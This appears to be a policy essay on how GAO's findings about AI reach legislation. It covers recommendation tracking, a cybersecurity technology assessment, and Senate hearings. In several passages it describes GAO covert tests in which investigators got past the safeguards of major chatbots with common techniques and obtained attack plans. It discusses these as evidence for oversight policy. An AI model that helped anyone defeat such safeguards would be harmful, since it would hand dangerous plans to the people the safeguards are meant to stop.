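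Agencies can also resist GAO. It recently reviewed six agencies' dealings with the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), the Trump administration's cost-cutting group. Agencies withheld records, so GAO could not establish the full extent of DOGE's access to their systems or whether officials had followed security rules (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Agencies withheld records needed to verify DOGE data safeguards, GAO says*). Two of the agencies challenged GAO's authority to investigate. This review also concerned safeguards, and GAO has a much stronger right to agencies' records than to a private company's.

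GAO does not appear to be reviewing CAISI's model testing, though it does audit other government AI offices. In October 2026, GAO reported that the Defense Department's chief AI office had problems with collaboration and staffing in its work on responsible AI, and recommended that the office define roles and address its workforce needs. In February, the House Science Committee asked GAO to examine federal and state AI laws, which is a different task from reviewing CAISI's tests (House Science Committee, 2026).

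A Senate bill to establish CAISI in law would require audits and reports by GAO and an inspector general, according to congress.wiki's unofficial summary, *Future of Artificial Intelligence Innovation Act of 2026* (2026). The leaders of a committee with jurisdiction could ask GAO for a review without waiting for that bill, and could ask it to count how many of CAISI's evaluations tested the safeguards that the public relies on.

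## How do GAO's findings reach legislation?

GAO cannot regulate AI developers, so if it finds that a safeguard fails, the developer doesn't have to change anything unless Congress passes a law or an agency uses an existing power. GAO's findings about federal agencies often lead to changes in law, but its findings about private developers have barely begun to. The clearest result so far is a promise of Senate hearings in January 2027.

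### From a report to a law

GAO staff usually brief the member or committee that asked for the work before the report is published, so congressional staff may already be writing questions or bill text when it comes out. A committee can then hold a hearing at which a GAO official testifies, but most reports never get one. GAO (2026) counts 47 testimonies and 663 products in fiscal 2026.

If a member of Congress wants to create a legal duty, staff write it into a bill. A committee that approves the bill normally publishes a report explaining it, and often includes instructions to agencies or to GAO. These instructions are not law, but agencies usually follow them because the same committee will be writing about those agencies again next year. GAO treats the instructions it receives as mandates.

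Most bills fail, so staff try to attach their provisions to the few that Congress passes almost every year, mainly the defense authorization act and the spending acts. According to GAO, the defense act for fiscal 2026 contains more than 60 directives "consistent with" its work, and that year's spending bills contain more than 30 provisions "informed by" it. One of the spending provisions concerns how federal and nonfederal bodies share information about cybersecurity threats.

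An act can also give GAO new work. The defense act for fiscal 2023 requires GAO every year through 2028 to list the recommendations that the Director of National Intelligence has not fully implemented. GAO's *Director of National Intelligence*, published in September 2026, is the fourth of these lists.

Congress can both request a GAO review and act on its findings, as GAO's October 2026 review of responsible AI in the Defense Department shows. In a 2024 report on the next year's defense bill, a Senate committee told GAO to examine how the department carries out and oversees its guidance on responsible AI. GAO made recommendations to the department's chief AI office and suggested that Congress consider directing the department to implement earlier GAO recommendations on AI. Congress could do so in another defense act.

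The review took about two years, and the department changed in the meantime. In August 2025 it moved the AI office down a level, with its head reporting to an under secretary instead of the deputy secretary. In January 2026 the department put speed first in a new strategy and said that responsible AI should use models free from usage policies that might limit lawful military applications. Those policies are among the safeguards that developers apply to their own products, and the committee had asked its question before the department decided it wanted some of them removed.

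### Who has to respond

What happens after publication depends heavily on the form GAO gives its conclusions.

| What GAO publishes | Whom it addresses | What follows | Example from 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recommendation | A federal agency | GAO tracks it until the agency acts or GAO closes it for another reason | Two recommendations on AI privacy to OMB, the White House budget office |
| Matter for congressional consideration | Congress | GAO tracks it, but Congress can ignore it | Directing the Defense Department to implement earlier recommendations on AI |
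| Policy option | Legislators, agencies, standards bodies, companies and others | Nobody has to respond | 16 options on AI and cybersecurity |
| Finding with no proposed action | Nobody in particular | Nobody has to respond | The covert tests of four AI platforms |

Agencies implement most of GAO's recommendations, but slowly. By January 2026, they had implemented 77% of the recommendations GAO issued five years earlier, according to Legis1, a site that covers Congress. The Defense Department's rate was 67%, Legis1 reported in a separate article. GAO adopted the five-year measure in fiscal 2025, according to its *Performance and Accountability Report* for that year. A recommendation about AI made in 2026 will therefore not count toward the rate until 2031.

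A second 77% figure is easy to confuse with this one. GAO's *Fiscal Year 2027 Performance Plan* reports that, by March 2026, Congress and agencies had fully or partly addressed 77% of the proposals in GAO's annual reports on duplicated federal programs. They had fully addressed 72%.

An implemented recommendation shows that an agency did what GAO asked, but the original problem may remain. If OMB added a list of privacy risks to its guidance, GAO could reasonably close the recommendation even if the list did not reduce how much personal data any agency's AI system leaked.

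GAO also made 36% fewer recommendations in fiscal 2026 than in fiscal 2025 (1,173, down from 1,833), while the number of products hardly changed.

Suggestions to Congress appear to do about as well. GAO has raised over 1,150 matters for congressional consideration since 2000, and nearly 80% of them have closed. In April 2026, GAO still listed 277 as open. Closed items were not necessarily implemented, because GAO also closes items that later events have made irrelevant. For example, of GAO's 139 recommendations to the Director of National Intelligence, the director's office had implemented 76, and GAO had closed another six for reasons such as the end of a program.

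GAO's new recommendations to the Defense Department's AI office add to an already long list. In July 2026 the department had 1,567 open GAO recommendations, including 53 that GAO called priorities. The number of priorities had fallen from 79 in a year, partly because GAO took the priority label off 16 of them. The department had implemented only 17, and GAO had added seven new ones.

In *Understanding Why Federal Oversight Recommendations Stay Open*, Paul (2026), a former federal official who also worked in an inspector general's office, examined why agencies complete some recommendations and not others. Paul found that clear wording helps, that agencies often lack the resources to do everything, and that findings often arrive too late to be useful. Attention from Congress strongly motivates agencies, but Congress has been giving them less of it. By these standards, GAO's request that the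 AI office define the roles in its collaborative forum and how often the forum meets should be fairly easy to satisfy, but GAO's request that the office address its workforce needs could stay open for years.

Paul also found that some agencies formally agree with a recommendation but have no plan to carry it out. An agency's reply is therefore testimonial evidence too, with the same weakness as a developer's statement that it tests its models.

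### The privacy recommendations

GAO did the March 2026 privacy report on the Comptroller General's own authority. It held a three-day online panel with 12 experts in January 2025 and listed the privacy risks and challenges they described. It then checked OMB's AI guidance to agencies against ten challenges that OMB could reasonably address. The guidance gave direction on two and did not fully address the other eight. GAO made two recommendations, asking OMB to fill the gaps by issuing new guidance or helping agencies share information. OMB did not comment on the draft.

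The standard came from a panel rather than a law, so OMB could object that it had never agreed to meet it. But GAO could make the full comparison because it had both documents. GAO had nothing comparable for the developers' privacy safeguards in 2024.

OMB's guidance applies to agencies, so the recommendations can affect AI developers only indirectly. If OMB named the ways a model can reveal sensitive data, an agency buying a chatbot might ask the seller for test results on each, and GAO could then request those results. This would happen only if OMB acts, agencies use the guidance in their contracts, and developers want the sale enough to agree.

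### What policy options look like

On November 20, 2026, two days after the covert tests became public, GAO released *AI and Cybersecurity* (2026), a technology assessment of how attackers and defenders use AI in computer security. It presents four policy goals and 16 options, which GAO calls a menu of alternatives, and sets out opportunities and considerations for each option.

GAO based the assessment on published literature, agency documents, interviews and a multi-day meeting of experts. These sources are enough to show that knowledgeable people see a problem and think an option might help, but they are much less useful for predicting how well the option would work. The table compares four of the options with the evidence in GAO's summary of the assessment.

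| Option | Evidence in GAO's summary | Does the evidence support it? |
|---|---|---|
| Improve the application of fundamental cybersecurity practices | In February 2026 a low-skilled attacker who used commercial AI reportedly got into devices that had weak passwords and no second login check | Yes. Better passwords and a second check would make this attack harder, with or without AI |
| Improve the sharing of information about cyber threats | Several experts named insufficient data sharing as a key challenge | Partly. The experts identify a need, but not how much more sharing would help |
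| Validate the output of AI security tools before and during use | There are no widely accepted criteria for evaluating what generative AI can do in attack or defense | Partly. The evidence shows why validation matters, and also that buyers have no agreed way to do it |
| Restrict autonomous and unpredictable AI in consequential functions until someone certifies it | Experts described technical problems and outdated frameworks | Weakly. Neither incident in the summary involves a defensive AI tool failing |

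The last option could also have a much larger effect than its wording suggests. GAO classes generative AI as "nondeterministic", meaning that the same input can produce different outputs, so the restriction could cover many of the tools that GAO credits with helping defenders find software flaws. The temporary restriction could also last a long time, because certification needs an accepted test and GAO found that none exists. A legislator who copied the option into a bill would need to specify who writes the test and by when.

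For general readers, GAO's *AI and Cybersecurity* summary page highlights more environments for testing AI and ways of governing it that allow safe adoption. Testing environments are a sensible but partial response to the lack of criteria, because an agency could build an excellent simulated network and still not know what score to require of a tool.

The 16 options are for people who use AI to defend networks, and none is specifically about the safeguards that developers put on general-purpose chatbots. This gap is surprising because the February attacker used several commercial AI services. GAO's covert tests gave Congress separate evidence that chatbots' safeguards can fail, but GAO did not propose a response.

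### A hearing and a queue

Mascaro reports that Senator Hassan announced her hearings on the day GAO released the results of its covert tests. She had requested the tests while in the minority, but the November elections had since given her party control of the Senate, so she could promise a hearing as well as issue a press statement.

At a hearing, senators could ask GAO's investigators about details missing from the public report, in a closed session if necessary, and question the companies about their own tests. But a hearing would not create any legal duty, and Hassan has not announced a bill based on GAO's tests.

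Representative August Pfluger, a Texas Republican who chairs a House subcommittee on counterterrorism, has asked for a different kind of evidence. In a letter published by the House Homeland Security Committee (2026), dated March 17, he put three questions to GAO:

- What is known about how AI has changed violent extremists' ability to conduct terrorist activities?
- How has extremists' use of AI changed the work of federal law enforcement and intelligence agencies?
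- How do those agencies work with technology companies to detect and limit such use?

These questions suit GAO's legal powers better than an inquiry into the companies, because agencies should have records of their dealings with AI companies. The answers could also help show how often people misuse AI in this way.

GAO accepted the request but told MeriTalk that the work was "awaiting staff" who were busy with other engagements. If a team started in January 2027 and took 20 months, as the privacy audit did, GAO would report in September 2028. The Congress that begins in January 2027 would then have about four months left, interrupted by an election. Bills not passed by the end of a Congress expire, and their sponsors have to reintroduce them.

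Pfluger began legislating before GAO reported its findings. In November 2025 the House passed his bill, which would require the Department of Homeland Security to assess every year how terrorist groups use generative AI. When MeriTalk reported on his letter, the Senate had not voted on the bill, which was in the committee that Hassan will lead. Unless the Senate passes it before the current Congress ends, Pfluger will have to reintroduce it as a member of the minority.

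### How the caveats disappeared

The covert tests also show how a finding can change on its way to lawmakers. In its published summary, GAO wrote that its prompts produced "feasible information that could assist a malicious actor". GAO included the caveats about users' experience and the safeguards' responses, and noted that investigators got around the safeguards with common techniques.

Dille (2026) had to compress GAO's finding into a headline, *Major AI platforms generated viable plans for terrorist attacks, GAO finds*, which omits the investigators' role in producing the plans. GAO's own title says that its testing "used" the platforms to create them. The line under the headline mentions the investigators and the safeguards that failed to stop them, but many people read only the headline.

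FedScoop's *Claude, ChatGPT, Gemini, and Grok produced viable terror plans in test* (2026) covers the safeguards more fully. According to GAO's Kevin Walsh, one company reviewed more than 300 of GAO's prompts. Its representatives said that its model had answered about a third harmlessly, refused a third, and redirected a third toward something less harmful. Walsh replied that the safeguards had still failed, because GAO got the information it was after. By the company's figures, its safeguards often worked, but GAO needed only a few failures to get that information.

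This careful article makes a small error in describing two drone attacks on the electrical grid. GAO's table lists one attack with a drone and one with firearms.

Hassan's statement omitted the remaining caveats. She said a terrorist could log on and "in less than 12 hours walk away with a concrete playbook" for a deadly attack. But the testers were professional investigators who found mistakes in the plans, such as roads in the wrong place, and two of the four plans were meant to cause economic harm.

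Hassan's alarm does have a basis in GAO's own words, since GAO wrote that it could have caused "grave harm" if it had been malicious and had carried out the plans. The short introduction on GAO's website includes the comparison between hours and "weeks or months" but omits the caveats about safeguards and users' experience. A senator's aide who read only that introduction could have written Hassan's statement in good faith.

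The missing caveats matter because they bear on which law would help. If beginners can get dangerous plans in an afternoon, Congress might want chatbots to refuse far more requests, though this would make things harder for chemistry students and novelists. If success takes a skilled person hundreds of prompts, companies have hundreds of chances to notice, and a law about monitoring accounts and reporting suspicious ones could achieve more. Because all the testers were professionals, GAO's tests are better evidence for the second situation, but they do not rule out the first.

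### Citation, influence and cause

No known federal bill on AI safeguards or training data from 2023 to 2026 cites GAO's findings about AI developers as a reason for its provisions. The Senate bill on CAISI would require GAO audits, but a bill can require future audits without relying on GAO's past findings.

The lack of a citation in a bill is weak evidence that GAO had no influence on it. Most bills contain no references, and a staff member who learned from a GAO briefing that developers disclose little about their training data could write a disclosure requirement without mentioning GAO. A citation also may not mean that GAO shaped the bill, because staff sometimes draft a bill first and then look for respectable sources to put in its opening findings.

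Political scientists faced the same problem when they studied OTA, Congress's former technology assessment office. David Whiteman distinguished three ways that congressional committees used OTA's work. Substantive use helps members who have no firm position form one. Elaborative use helps members refine a position they already hold, and strategic use gives them arguments to defend it.

Hassan seems to have used the covert tests mainly for strategic reasons. She had been pressing AI companies about scams since at least December 2025, and by early 2026 she and a Republican colleague, Joni Ernst, had called for a coordinated response to AI-enabled cyberattacks. The tests probably did not persuade her that AI was dangerous, but they may have led her to move AI safety to the front of her committee's schedule.

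Bruce Bimber argued in *The Politics of Expertise in Congress* (1996) that the Office of Technology Assessment became neutral largely because it served many committees and both parties, any of which could turn against it. GAO is in a similar position. Opposing sides can both use a neutral report, so its effect on legislation is hard to trace. One senator could cite GAO's 2024 assessment to argue that companies already follow common safety practices, and another could cite it to argue that nobody has checked whether those practices work.

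In 1983 OTA reviewed the existing research on lie detectors and found very little scientific evidence that polygraph tests were valid for screening employees. In 1988 Congress barred most private employers from using them that way. The study clearly informed the debate, but unions and civil liberties groups had been campaigning against the tests for years, and Congress might have acted without it. The case is an encouraging precedent for GAO because the law bound private companies. But OTA could draw on published studies of whether the tests worked, while in 2024 GAO had very few equivalent studies of developers' safeguards.

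To argue that a GAO report caused a provision, a researcher would want evidence that the text appeared after the report, matches a distinctive GAO proposal, and had few other advocates. GAO's claims about its own influence vary a lot in how well they meet these criteria. GAO's *Performance and Accountability Report* for fiscal 2025 lists provisions of that year's major tax and spending law that GAO says its work contributed to. One extends by nine years the life of a data analytics center that fights fraud in pandemic aid, and GAO had specifically recommended making that center permanent. Another limits how states can use taxes on health care providers to fund Medicaid, saving an estimated $191 billion over ten years. Many members of Congress wanted to cut Medicaid spending for their own reasons, so GAO's influence on that provision is much harder to establish.

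GAO often describes its influence on legislation carefully. A directive that is "consistent with" its work may have resulted entirely from that work or not at all. Counting such directives measures how often Congress and GAO agree, rather than how much GAO influenced Congress.

### Should Congress act on incomplete evidence?

The case for waiting is strongest for rules that need a measurement nobody has yet. *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (Khan, 2026) reviews line by line OpenAI's June 2026 proposal for a federal law, which would require developers to evaluate severe risks and have independent auditors check their compliance. Khan found that the proposal relies on test methods, definitions and qualified assessors that do not yet exist. Several of the duties depend on the term "severe risk", which has no definition.

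Congress made this mistake in 2022, when it passed a law requiring operators of critical infrastructure to report cyber incidents. Four years later, Khan writes, there was still no settled definition of which incidents count. A law requiring "effective" AI safeguards could likewise leave lawyers disputing what "effective" means while companies carry on as before.

Taking the steps in the wrong order can also do harm. OpenAI's proposal would override state laws on the same risks. Khan warns that if that part took effect first, state rules in force would disappear before the federal replacement could function. A hurried law could then leave the country with fewer enforceable safeguards than it has now.

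Those who want Congress to act can reply that the evidence may not improve by itself. Waiting makes sense if someone is collecting the missing information. GAO can repeat its covert tests at any time, so a year's delay could produce a better estimate of how often safeguards fail. But GAO could not evaluate training data in 2024 because developers would not share the details, and another year of voluntary requests is unlikely to change that. A serious attack could also happen during the delay, and Congress may legislate worse in the weeks after one.

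The two positions conflict less if we separate the proposed laws by how much they assume. A rule that a safeguard must block 99.9% of dangerous requests assumes that people agree on what to count and that test results predict how the safeguard performs outside the test. Neither is true yet. A rule that developers must keep dated results of their safety tests, including failures, assumes only that they run tests, which GAO's interviewees said they do. If this rule proved useless, Congress could repeal it, and companies would have used some storage space and staff time.

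Khan thinks Congress could put public reporting by developers into effect sooner than the rest of OpenAI's proposal, because companies and states already have templates. But she points out that a company would write its own report and decide what to remove as a trade secret. She proposes that the company also file a complete, confidential version with a regulator. If that regulator were a federal agency, GAO could ask for it too. Congress would then get the evidence it needs to decide on stricter rules without first having to settle what counts as a safe model.
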